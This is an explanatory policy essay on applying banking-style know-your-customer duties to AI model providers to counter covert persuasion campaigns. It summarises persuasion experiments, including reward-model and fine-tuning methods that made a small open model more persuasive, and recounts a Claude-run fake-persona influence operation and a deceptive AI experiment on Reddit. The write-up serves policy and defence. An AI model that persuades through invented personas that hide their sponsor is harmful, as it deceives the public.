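# Know-your-customer obligations for providers of persuasion-capable AI models

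## What know-your-customer duties are and why they are proposed for AI persuasion

A know-your-customer (KYC) duty legally requires a business to establish who its customer is, understand what the customer wants the service for, monitor how the customer uses it, and act on suspicion. Banks have had such duties for decades because most profitable crimes eventually require a bank account. Since 2023, companies and researchers have proposed extending them to parts of the AI industry. Some proposals cover firms that rent out computing power. Others cover model providers, which offer AI models to the public or to other businesses through an app, through a programming interface (API) that lets a customer's own software send requests to the model, or by publishing the model for download.

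Persuasion is one use of AI that might justify know-your-customer (KYC) duties. A persuasion campaign is an organised effort to change the views or behaviour of many people. Most are lawful, such as those routinely run by political parties, charities, shoe companies and health ministries. A covert influence operation is a persuasion campaign that hides who is behind it or what they want. Language models make both cheaper. The person paying for a covert operation may not be the one writing the prompts, and the model's provider may know little more about its customer than an email address and a card number. A KYC duty would require the provider to find out more about who its customer is.

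### The duty in banking

Know-your-customer rules broadly require a bank to identify the customer, find out who owns the customer and what the account is for, monitor the account, and report suspicious activity to the authorities. According to *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*, guidance from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), when a company opens an account, the bank must identify and verify every individual who owns 25 percent or more of the company, as well as an individual who controls it. These people are called the company's beneficial owners.

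The parts depend on one another, because a bank needs a record of what a customer does to recognise payments that are unusual for that customer. For example, if a bank has recorded a customer as a neighbourhood bakery, it has reason to ask questions when the account starts sending large sums abroad every week.

When the system fails, regulators normally punish the bank for its procedures rather than for the customer's crime. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, fined the app-based bank Monzo £21.1 million for inadequate controls between 2018 and 2020. Monzo had accepted customers who gave well-known London landmarks as their address, and it later signed up more than 34,000 high-risk customers after the FCA had forbidden it to open accounts for such customers. The FCA based the fine on those failings, not on proof that any particular customer had laundered money.

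Prosecutors do sometimes accuse a bank of taking part in money laundering. Fortune (2024) reported that Toronto-Dominion's American bank was the first bank to plead guilty in the United States to conspiracy to commit money laundering, in a settlement worth about $3.1 billion. Even in that case, the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* also describes charges for two procedural failures: lacking an adequate compliance programme and filing inaccurate reports of cash transactions.

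American regulators are still deciding how flawed a bank's procedures must be to justify a penalty. In April FinCEN (2026) proposed to separate flaws in the design of a bank's programme from flaws in its day-to-day running. According to the accounting firm BDO, the proposal would also reserve enforcement for "significant or systemic" failures. It had not become law by August.

Liability for failing to identify customers is appealing in cases of persuasion because it does not require proof that particular posts changed particular votes, which is hard to establish. A regulator can instead prove that a company never asked for its customer's name.

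### How the idea reached AI

Concern about automated propaganda and the idea of borrowing know-your-customer rules from banking arose separately. In January 2023, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry et al., 2023) identified four things a propagandist needs, each of which offers a point for intervention: a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the text, and an audience that comes to believe it. To restrict access, a model provider could ask applicants what they wanted the model for and cut them off if their use differed too much from what they had said. It could also admit only trusted institutions, cap each user's output, or review accounts that sent unusually many requests. Finally, it could forbid customers to build applications that pass strangers' text straight to the model, since a propagandist might otherwise gain access through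 someone else's chatbot.

Two predictions by Goldstein and colleagues explain why access to models deserves attention. First, investigators often catch campaigns because the same text appears on many accounts, and a model that words every message differently removes that clue. Second, propagandists-for-hire might gain an edge by automating their writing. If these predictions are right, social platforms will find it harder to spot campaigns from the text alone, and commercial contractors who buy access to models like any other business customer will do more of the work.

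Goldstein and colleagues were not especially hopeful about the remedy. OpenAI had once made applicants declare a purpose, but had since replaced that system with a faster, more automated sign-up. A provider that vets its customers closely can expect to lose some of them to a provider that does not, so the restrictions work only if enough providers adopt them. They also stop working once freely available models are good enough for propaganda. Goldstein and colleagues still saw some value in denying propagandists the best models while those remained better than the freely available ones. Their list contains nothing about who owns the customer or about telling the authorities.

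Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) introduced the banking vocabulary that May. It proposed "KY3C", under which AI companies would know their cloud, their customers and their content. The developer of a powerful model would "know the cloud" by training and running it only in licensed data centres. For "sensitive uses", the company that dealt directly with the customer would have to know who that customer was. This could be the developer, the maker of an application or the cloud operator, and Microsoft left open who should collect which data. "Know your content" meant labelling video and recordings that a machine had made or altered, so that the public could tell. Microsoft raised its concern about deception and the health of democracy under "know your content", and proposed these labels as the response. The customer check served other purposes, chiefly supporting a licensing system for the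 most capable models.

Later that year Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, worked the analogy out in detail. Under their scheme, companies that rent out computing power would identify any customer whose purchases approached the amount needed to train a leading model. They would trace the customer's beneficial owners, obtain a general statement of purpose, watch for changes in use, and report customers who matched a government-set "high-risk" profile. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the level of computation used for leading models of the day, such as GPT-4, which would have covered only a handful of models. They wanted to warn the government of sudden advances in capability and to close a gap in export controls, since Chinese organisations that could not buy restricted chips could still rent time on them. They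 mention misinformation and electoral interference among the risks of AI, but they focus on the development of models and exclude large-scale deployment in a footnote.

A firm that uses a finished model to write social media posts trains nothing, so it would never come near such a threshold. A persuasion duty would also require more information about how customers use the service. Egan and Heim could promise a fairly private scheme because a computing provider can learn much of what it needs from the order and the bill, such as how many chips the customer used, how they were connected, and for how many hours. But a bill doesn't distinguish a covert political campaign from a retailer's customer service desk. To tell them apart, someone has to look at what the customer says it is doing or at what it actually asks the model to write.

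*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still presents KYC for cloud computing as a proposal, and still as a way to control who can train frontier systems. But an explainer by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, separates computing providers' checks on developers from AI companies' checks on users. Its user check closely follows the one banks use, starting with proof of identity, then a risk profile, then a report to law enforcement. The explainer lists synthetic biology, cyberattack and weapons manufacture as the capabilities to guard, but not persuasion.

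### From sponsor to audience

A persuasion campaign that uses an AI model can run through five parties. A sponsor wants opinion moved and pays for it. A contractor does the work. A model provider supplies the text, and sometimes the planning; a social platform carries the result; an audience reads it. Sponsors can do the work themselves, but contractors are not hard to find. The NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, buys fake engagement every year to test whether platforms remove it, and in its sixth round found such services still widely available. (It tests them on non-political posts, so the finding concerns the market and not any particular campaign.)

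Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025) describes an "influence-as-a-service" operation that used the company's AI model, Claude, to run more than 100 fake political personas on X and Facebook. The operation appeared to be a commercial service with clients in several countries, each with its own political messages. Claude wrote replies in each persona's voice and language, and decided whether the persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post, based on the client's objectives.

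The Hacker News (2025), drawing on Anthropic's report, reported at least four campaigns. One set of messages praised the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation. Others discussed energy security for European readers and cultural identity for Iranian readers. The operation also promoted Albanian figures, as well as politicians and development projects in Kenya. The operators stored each persona's attributes and history in structured files to keep it consistent across platforms, and instructed the accounts to answer accusations of being bots with humour and sarcasm.

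| Party | In the 2025 case | Position under a KYC duty |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | The paying clients, whom Anthropic did not name | Neither the customer nor, merely by paying, a beneficial owner |
| Contractor | The influence-for-hire service that used Claude | The customer |
| Contractor's owner | Whoever owned or controlled the service; not named | The beneficial owner |
| Model provider | Anthropic | The company that would carry the duty |
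| Social platform | X and Facebook | A separate business with its own rules |
| Audience | People behind tens of thousands of authentic accounts | No dealings with the provider |

The sponsor is the hardest party to identify with a check borrowed from banking. The clients benefited from the operation, but banks define a beneficial owner as someone who owns or controls the customer, and a client who only pays an invoice does neither. A provider that copied the banks' ownership check, even if it did so perfectly, could learn who owned the contractor without learning who wanted Kenyan voters to think better of a particular politician. To reach the sponsor, the duty has to require providers to ask about the customer's purpose. Egan and Heim saw a similar problem with rented computing power, and suggested that providers ask about anyone to whom the customer sublets it and treat unclear funding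 as a warning sign. A contractor can lie about its clients, but the provider then has a record of the answer, which later use of the account may contradict.

The case also provides the best argument for putting a duty on the model provider rather than relying on the platforms alone. People on X and Facebook saw a sarcastic reply from what looked like a person. One operator had sent Claude the instruction to be sarcastic, the personas' political alignments, and the rules for choosing which posts to boost, and no single platform saw all of this.

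However, Anthropic found the operation through its own monitoring and banned the accounts without a KYC law. A legal duty would have to add something to that, perhaps a verified name on file and a report to someone outside the company, much as banks send confidential suspicious activity reports to the authorities. A ban alone does not stop a contractor from buying access elsewhere, and Anthropic could not confirm that a state was involved, only that the messages were consistent with state-affiliated campaigns.

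Nobody knows how much harm the operation did. Anthropic reported that none of its content went viral and that the operators aimed for long, steady engagement. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a recent conference paper, uses the case to point out a weakness in the Breakout Scale, a common measure of how far operations spread. An operation that does not need wide exposure will score low on the scale whether or not it works. The operation engaged with tens of thousands of accounts, but there is no published evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

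### The law in late 2026

No US or EU law appears to impose a KYC duty on model providers to address the risk that their customers might run persuasion campaigns. Several existing or proposed rules are similar enough to be mistaken for such a duty. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a provider might choose to check customers to help comply. However, Article 55 is about the model's risks, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that these providers typically cannot see the harms in a particular deployment.

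The GUARD Act, a US bill to protect children from chatbots, would in practice require identity checks for every user, including adults, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act*. An age check would reveal little about who owns a corporate customer or whom it works for. Another pending bill, the Secure AI Act, would give the National Security Agency access to frontier models, according to the law firm King & Spalding. That bill concerns what the government knows about models rather than what providers know about their customers. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal that cloud companies identify their foreign customers is similar to Egan and Heim's scheme because both apply to computing power.

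China's real-name rules tie online accounts to verified identities, and they extend to services that generate content with AI. They let the authorities identify the person behind an account, which is the first part of a KYC duty, but they are part of the state's general control of information, a much broader purpose than countering covert persuasion.

Elsewhere, companies have mostly set up their own checks. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four large vendors of model access, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, and finds that all of them offer some way to tie requests to an authenticated account and keep logs, which it distinguishes from "full regulatory KYC". Under a policy due to take effect in July 2026, Anthropic may ask some users with flagged accounts for a passport or driving licence and a selfie, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID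 for some users* (2026). One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), explicitly promises KYC screening for users with "high output needs", but a hundred personas that post a few short comments a day might never produce enough text to be screened.

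## Deciding which models and which campaigns the duty covers

A legislator who wants to impose a KYC duty on model providers has to decide which models the duty covers and which customer campaigns providers should look for. Both questions were easier for banking law, because banks are licensed institutions and statutes define money laundering as a crime. Nobody licenses persuasive models, and persuading people is ordinary work for advertisers, charities and politicians.

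For models, persuasiveness itself is the natural place to look for a boundary. Researchers can measure it, up to a point.

### How persuasive the models are

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of measurements, from three survey experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 0-to-100 scale, talked with one of 19 language models for two to ten turns, and then rated the statements again. The researchers told the model which side to argue on one of 707 issues and randomly assigned it one of eight persuasion strategies. They measured the effect as the difference in average opinion, in points on this scale, between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

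Bigger models were more persuasive, but not by much. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) was associated with an extra 1.59 points. Size had no reliable relation to persuasiveness among models that companies had post-trained with their own methods. Post-training is the further training a model gets after it has learned from a mass of text, and it can affect persuasiveness more than size does. OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.62 points and its March 2025 version by 11.76. The two are thought to be the same size, so the difference came from post-training. The newer version also beat GPT-4.5 (10.51) and xAI's Grok-3 (9.05), both probably much larger models.

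Hackenburg and colleagues then trained models to persuade. Having them imitate some 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added almost nothing. Adding a reward model worked better. This second model was trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the listener's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least a dozen replies and the reward model chose one. This method increased the persuasive effect of two open-weight models by 2.32 points on average. The smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, about 0.6 points.

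Instructions made a difference of similar size. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as recasting an argument in the listener's moral terms, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added only 0.43 points.

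Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81 percent of all the models' claims as accurate, but the share for the March 2025 GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 percent when they told it to use information. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate. Falsehood does not seem to be what persuades people, since a large Llama model told to fabricate information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A duty triggered by false content would therefore target what seems to be a side effect of making models more persuasive.

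*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models and compared them with real campaign advertisements. Its two experiments, with 19,145 participants, covered a $15 minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for immigrants without legal status. On immigration, a conversation with a chatbot raised support for the policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, and a short video advertisement raised it by 13.5 points. In the second experiment, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over 18.7 percent of participants, GPT-5 15.6 percent, Gemini 3 14.7 percent and Grok 4 11.8 percent, after subtracting the change among people who saw no chatbot. The comparison with advertisements somewhat favours the chatbots, because someone who types replies through seven turns pays more attention than someone watching a minute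 of video, though a campaign might want a chatbot for that reason.

The ranking of the models depended on the prompt. Chen and colleagues borrowed the "use information" instruction from Hackenburg and colleagues and found that it increased the effects of Claude and Grok but nearly halved GPT-5's, from 20.4 points to 11.0. With the plain instruction, GPT-5 had a larger effect than Claude.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, studied a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They started with a version altered to refuse fewer requests, but it still refused to write persuasively until they trained it on conspiracy websites. They then trained it on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments. On ten political issues, 835 Americans read either a neutral text or personalised arguments from one of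 the models. Average attitude change was 0.103 on the researchers' scale after the conspiracy training and 0.178 after the persuasion training. Training on the paired arguments had no measurable further effect. GPT-4, an older commercial model, did no better than the neutral text.

This result is in tension with the earlier one, because here training by imitation worked. The starting models differed, and so did the format, since Dalmiere and colleagues used written texts rather than conversations. Their study is also weaker, because they had not registered their plan in advance, the data violated the assumptions of their main analysis, and the gain from persuasion training was modest, at 0.3 of a standard deviation. But both teams made a small, freely available model noticeably more persuasive, which matters more for the scope of a duty than the method they used.

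These numbers don't predict what a campaign would achieve, partly because the participants were paid. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main limit on AI persuasion may be whether people will have long, fact-heavy political conversations without being paid. Conversations with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 were also 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, but the fake personas in the 2025 influence-for-hire case wrote short comments. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

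Opinions about candidates may also be harder to move than opinions about policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment published in *Nature* in which about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris. In a real election, the other side would respond with its own arguments.

However, the experiments may greatly understate a campaign's effect because they measure only one or two conversations, while a campaign can return to the same people for months, through many accounts, at little extra cost. The survey results are useful for comparing models under identical conditions, but they give a poor estimate of how many votes a model could change, and a law should not rely on them for that.

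### What could trigger the duty

Suppose a legislature applied the duty to any model that moves opinion by at least ten points in a test like that of Hackenburg and colleagues, while a rival proposal set a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on severe AI risks that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, uses the same compute figure. The table applies both thresholds to models from the study. The compute figures for the commercial models are outside estimates.

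| Model | Effect on opinion (points) | Training compute (operations) | Over 10 points? | Over 10²⁶ operations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.76 | about 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.51 | about 2.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Grok-3 | 9.05 | about 4.6 × 10²⁶ | No | Yes |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.62 | about 3.8 × 10²⁵ | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B with reward model | about 9 | about 7.5 × 10²³ | No | No |
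| Llama 3.1 8B without it | about 6 | about 7.5 × 10²³ | No | No |

The compute threshold excludes the most persuasive model in the table but includes Grok-3, which was less persuasive. Lowering it to 10²⁵ would cover both versions of GPT-4o, but Llama 3.1 8B's training compute would still be more than ten times below the threshold.

The persuasion line would be hard to administer, even if it looks better in principle. GPT-4o crossed it between one version and the next, so a provider would have to retest after every significant update, and each test would need thousands of people to distinguish nine points from ten. The result also depends on the prompt. Averaged over the models in the study, telling a model only to be persuasive gives a result below ten points, while telling it to use information gives one above ten. The format matters just as much. The gap between conversations and written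 messages implies that GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 would each score only about seven points if the test used 200-word messages, so neither would count as persuasive, and providers would have good reason to argue for that version of the test.

Even the word "points" is ambiguous. Hackenburg and colleagues report the average movement on a 100-point scale, while Chen and colleagues report the change in the share of people who take a given side. All four models in the November 2025 experiment exceed ten points on that second measure, including Grok 4, the weakest. A statute would have to specify the question, audience, prompt, format and method of calculation, and keep those specifications up to date.

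If the threshold were lowered to nine points, Grok-3 would clear it by 0.05 points, and the Llama model with the reward model would be roughly at the threshold. A five-point threshold would cover every model in the table, including a small one that anyone can download, so it would no longer distinguish between them.

Some researchers have tried to make testing cheaper by replacing the human listeners. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had models persuade another language model, and showed that training could make even a three-billion-parameter model much better at it. They asked 45 people whether the listener model's changes in opinion were sensible, and on the whole they were. But a legal threshold based on this test would measure how well a model persuades the listener they used, Llama 3.1 8B, rather than people. Cheng and You also cite earlier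 work in which models' ratings of persuasiveness matched human judgements poorly.

Company size is easier to establish than compute or persuasiveness. The main obligations in the U.S. House of Representatives bill apply only to developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Rules like that spare small firms paperwork and make sense for a risk that depends on enormous training runs. But a firm selling a persuasion-trained Llama 3.1 8B to political consultants would fall far below the thresholds and be exempt from those obligations.

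The last option is to base the duty on the type of service, so that a provider would have to check customers who buy certain kinds of access, whatever the model's score. These could include software access for sending requests in bulk, tools for retraining a model on the customer's own data, and agents that can post to social media. The methods used by Hackenburg and colleagues support this approach. The reward model that made the small Llama much more persuasive was a version of GPT-4o, which they trained through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service. A duty covering fine-tuning would have required OpenAI to record the customer's identity, even though the finished Llama system had no commercial provider to which a duty could apply.

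The drawback of listing services is that the checks would also cover ordinary software companies, which buy the same access for customer support or translation. A full bank-style check on each of them would cost a great deal and find very little. The sensible arrangement is a light check for the listed services and a heavier one where the customer's purpose or conduct gives a reason for it. Persuasion tests would still be useful as evidence that a particular model deserves closer watching, but their results depend too much on the test set-up to decide who the law covers.

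Whether a model will argue for a position on request is a poor trigger too. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme positions on subjects such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro almost always did. But extreme requests are the easy cases, and most influence operations ask for something that looks more like an ordinary policy argument. When Chen and colleagues asked chatbots for arguments about the minimum wage, the chatbots complied in all but one of the conversations, as they should.

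### Persuasion in safety frameworks and frontier-AI laws

In their published frameworks for testing new models for severe risks, AI companies have tried to decide when persuasion is dangerous enough to need special treatment, but they have not settled on an answer.

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and graded each from low to critical. It rated GPT-4o's persuasiveness as medium. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the critical level as requiring content that could "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief contrary to their interests. Nothing in the experiments comes close to that, so a duty that applied only at the critical level would cover no model that anyone has tested.

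In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked risk category. Its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Persuasion would fall under other policies, including limits on using OpenAI's products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory issue. The blogger thezvi agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but said this does not excuse OpenAI from tracking it.

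A risk can fail OpenAI's criteria and still justify a KYC duty. The criteria suit a catastrophe that nobody can undo once it starts, whereas most influence operations are slow and a platform can delete the accounts. Money laundering is also slow, and banks can close the accounts involved, but governments still require banks to identify their customers.

By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and so add to expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls the threshold exploratory and does not quantify it. It asks for only moderate protection against theft of such a model, reasoning that the harm would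 build slowly and that society can defend itself. Its list of possible safeguards for a model that reaches the threshold includes identity checks on users, which it calls "user verification".

When Google DeepMind decides whether a release is acceptable, its framework allows it to consider that other public models are similarly capable and have weaker safeguards, since its own release then adds little risk. If a legislator copied this clause, a provider could use it to escape the duty almost at once, because small open models can already match some commercial ones at persuasion.

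Google DeepMind (2026) describes experiments that compare people who talked to a model told to manipulate them, people who talked to a model without that explicit instruction, and people who saw no AI. The experiments measure both whether manipulation works and how readily the model uses it. The second measure could help distinguish manipulation from persuasion, which a test of opinion change alone cannot do.

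European rules led OpenAI to address manipulation again. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives providers of the most powerful models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, and asks them to address risks including harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets such legal requirements, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for its own decisions. The newer document counts influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion as harmful manipulation. OpenAI sets three capability tiers for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation, and says that monitoring for it after release may work better than testing before release. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses harmful manipulation, alongside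 weapons and cybersecurity.

OpenAI has an interest in avoiding a threshold, but its argument fits the experiments. How much a model persuades depends heavily on the prompt, any extra training and the format, and the customer controls all three. If monitoring customers is the better safeguard, as OpenAI says, a duty to know who they are follows fairly naturally. OpenAI's argument is also a reason to apply the duty to types of service rather than to models that reach a certain score.

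American frontier-AI law offers almost no basis for deciding which models and campaigns the duty should cover. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a catastrophic risk means a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A model that helped a foreign government swing an election would meet neither requirement. Even a stock market panic would not count, because the bill's definition of property excludes falls in the value of shares.

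State law is similar. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares an earlier federal draft with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all now enacted. It finds largely the same definitions, with a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations and risks measured in deaths, injuries and property damage. Adding persuasion to these laws would mean changing both the threshold and the definition of harm. A separate statute would probably be simpler, and a state could pass one without necessarily conflicting with the federal draft. That draft would block state laws on developing models for three years, but not laws on how companies offer and distribute them, which would include a KYC duty.

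### Campaigns without an underlying crime

Money laundering means handling the proceeds of another crime, such as drug dealing, fraud or bribery. A bank that suspects laundering therefore knows what kind of wrongdoing it is looking for, though it need not prove the underlying crime.

A model provider might see a customer generate ten thousand comments in favour of a gas pipeline. Writing them is lawful, paying someone to write them usually is too, and keeping quiet about the payment often is as well. If the provider files a report, it has to say what it suspects, and often it could say only that someone is trying to change people's minds. Chen and colleagues similarly call persuasion a legitimate part of democratic debate and locate the risk in particular conditions, such as foreign interference or the manipulation of vulnerable people.

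This objection is a serious one to copying banks' reporting rules, but a much weaker one to copying their identity checks, because banks also identify customers they don't suspect of a crime. They also refuse some customers, such as people under sanctions, because of who they are, regardless of where their money came from. A legislature could therefore require identification across the listed services and limit investigation, refusal and reporting to a narrower class of campaigns, which it would still have to define.

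Five features could plausibly bring a campaign under the duty: a hidden sponsor, fake personas, foreign direction, fraud, and election offences. The following cases are a reasonable test of these features. A political party asks a model for twenty versions of a leaflet and tries them on a survey panel. A charity writes an appeal for famine relief. A government secretly pays a contractor to run accounts that pose as local citizens of another country.

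In the remaining case, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts from late 2024 until early 2025 on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to the forum's moderators, who made the experiment public in April 2025, the accounts posed as invented people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some of the comments, the researchers used another model to infer the reader's age, sex and politics from past posts. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. In a draft, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed minds several times as often as human comments, but they decided not to publish after people protested. Their result is suggestive at best, since the forum attracts people who have asked to hear opposing arguments.

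| Definition | Party testing messages | Charity appeal | Covert state campaign | Zurich experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden sponsor | Yes, if the panel is not told who is asking | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fake personas | No, unless role-play counts | No, unless it invents a victim | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign direction | No | Yes, if its head office is abroad | Yes | Yes, for readers outside Switzerland |
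| Fraud | No | Only if it lies about the money | Usually no | No |
| Election offences | Only if it breaks campaign rules | No | Only near an election, and not everywhere | No |

Fraud and election offences are the closest equivalents to the crimes underlying the banks' duty, and a provider could report either without embarrassment. But a duty limited to those offences would miss most of the campaigns it is meant to cover. A covert campaign need not take anyone's money, and it can run for years without mentioning a candidate. For example, one client of the 2025 influence-for-hire operation wanted to promote the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business.

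A test based on foreign direction would cover the state campaign, but it would also cover an international charity that answers to a head office in another country. It would cover the Zurich researchers too, since their university is a public institution and, for most people on Reddit, a foreign one. The test would miss a government that secretly runs fake accounts against its own citizens. Foreign direction is also hard to prove, as Anthropic found in the 2025 case.

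A hidden sponsor comes closer to what people object to, though parties and companies routinely withhold their names while testing a message because knowing the sponsor would change the answers. Fake personas pose a different problem, because prompts written to test a message may look very like those written to prepare fake accounts. A party can ask a model to play a retired miner or a young mother to guess how such voters would react to a leaflet. The difference is whether the party keeps the persona for internal use or someone uses it to post on Facebook as a real person.

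A definition that combines the two features works better than one based on either alone. It would cover a campaign that publishes messages from invented people, presents those people to the audience as real, and conceals who is responsible. That includes the state campaign and the Zurich experiment, but not the party's leaflet test or the charity's signed appeal. Foreign direction or an approaching election could make a report more urgent, but neither would be required for one. OpenAI's restriction on political campaigning and lobbying is based on subject instead, which is simpler to explain but would include the party and leave out much of the work done for the Emirates.

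Some researchers will complain that the joint definition covers them. It should cover the Zurich project, but it would not cover the much larger experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, whose participants had given informed consent.

The Zurich case also shows how little an identity check can do by itself. The researchers could have passed one by truthfully giving OpenAI or any other provider their names, their university and their purpose, which was research into persuasion, because the people they deceived were Reddit users. To notice the problem, the provider would have had to ask what the audience was going to be told, and the prompts would not necessarily have shown that. Invented people appear in the text a customer requests, but a sponsor's name may be added to a leaflet after the model has generated the text, or left off entirely.

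## Identifying the customer and the purpose

Banks check their customers by following Recommendation 10 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. A bank first identifies the customer, then verifies the identity from reliable and independent sources, identifies the beneficial owner, and establishes what the customer wants the account for. It adjusts the depth of the check to the risk and keeps the information current. FATF cannot bind banks directly, so countries write its standards into their own laws, and some of the differences between those laws matter for persuasion-capable AI models.

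A model provider has three main kinds of customer. A chatbot subscriber is usually one person paying by the month. An API account usually belongs to a business whose software sends the requests. A reseller sells access to its own customers, so the provider may see only one account for thousands of users.

### Names, documents and owners

American banks must collect an individual's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account, and verify the person's identity within a reasonable time. They can use documents, such as a passport, or other methods, such as comparing this information with a credit agency's records. For a company, they look at registration papers. FATF also expects a bank to check that whoever opens an account for a company has the authority to do so.

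A provider could verify a chatbot subscriber's identity with a passport and a selfie. For an API account, it could look the company up in a public register and verify one employee who is responsible for the account. Neither check proves who will use the account afterwards, and people sell verified accounts.

A reseller can pass the provider's customer check without revealing anything about its own customers. FATF lets a bank rely on another firm's check, but the bank stays responsible for that check and must be able to get the documents without delay. Under a similar rule for AI, resellers would identify their customers, and the provider could demand a customer's name when someone used the reseller's account suspiciously. The provider would be responsible if the reseller had never asked for the name.

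American banks apply the 25 percent ownership threshold mechanically, but FATF mentions that figure only as an example. If a bank finds nobody above the threshold, or doubts that the largest shareholder is in charge, FATF expects it to look for people who control the company in other ways, such as through a shareholder agreement. The bank identifies the most senior manager instead only if that search fails.

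FATF's definition of a beneficial owner also includes a person on whose behalf someone else conducts a transaction, which in a persuasion campaign might be the sponsor. A contractor that opens an API account solely to serve one client is arguably buying access on that client's behalf. The argument is much weaker if the contractor uses one account for a dozen clients, because each client is paying for the contractor's work, not for access to a model. A legislator who wants the sponsor's name should require it explicitly rather than rely on a definition written for money transfers.

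### Purpose, risk and repetition

A bank can work with a vague statement of purpose because it can check the statement against the customer's payments. But a model provider would learn almost nothing from an answer like "marketing", since a shoe company and a covert influence contractor could both give it truthfully. It would learn more by asking who the customer is working for, whether the customer will publish the text and under whose name, and whether readers will know who is responsible. These questions fit a duty aimed at campaigns that present invented people as real and conceal who is behind them.

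Asking every chatbot subscriber these questions would make little sense, since most want help with an email or homework. An API customer could answer them on the sign-up form. A reseller would have to ask its own customers, because a reseller's purpose is always resale.

Some customers will make false declarations, but the provider could close an account for that alone, and a law could make a false declaration an offence in itself.

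The answers also help the provider rate the customer's risk. FATF's guidance treats unusually complex ownership, shareholders who hold shares for someone else, and unexplained business from abroad as signs of higher risk. A bank that sees them should ask for more information, find out where the money comes from, get a senior manager's approval and watch the account more closely. Most of this would carry over to AI. Banks also give extra scrutiny to senior politicians and officials because they are exposed to bribery, but model providers that copied this practice would look hardest at politicians who campaign under their own names, which is about as open as persuasion gets. Better warning signs would be a contractor that will not name its client, or software that posts through many profiles.

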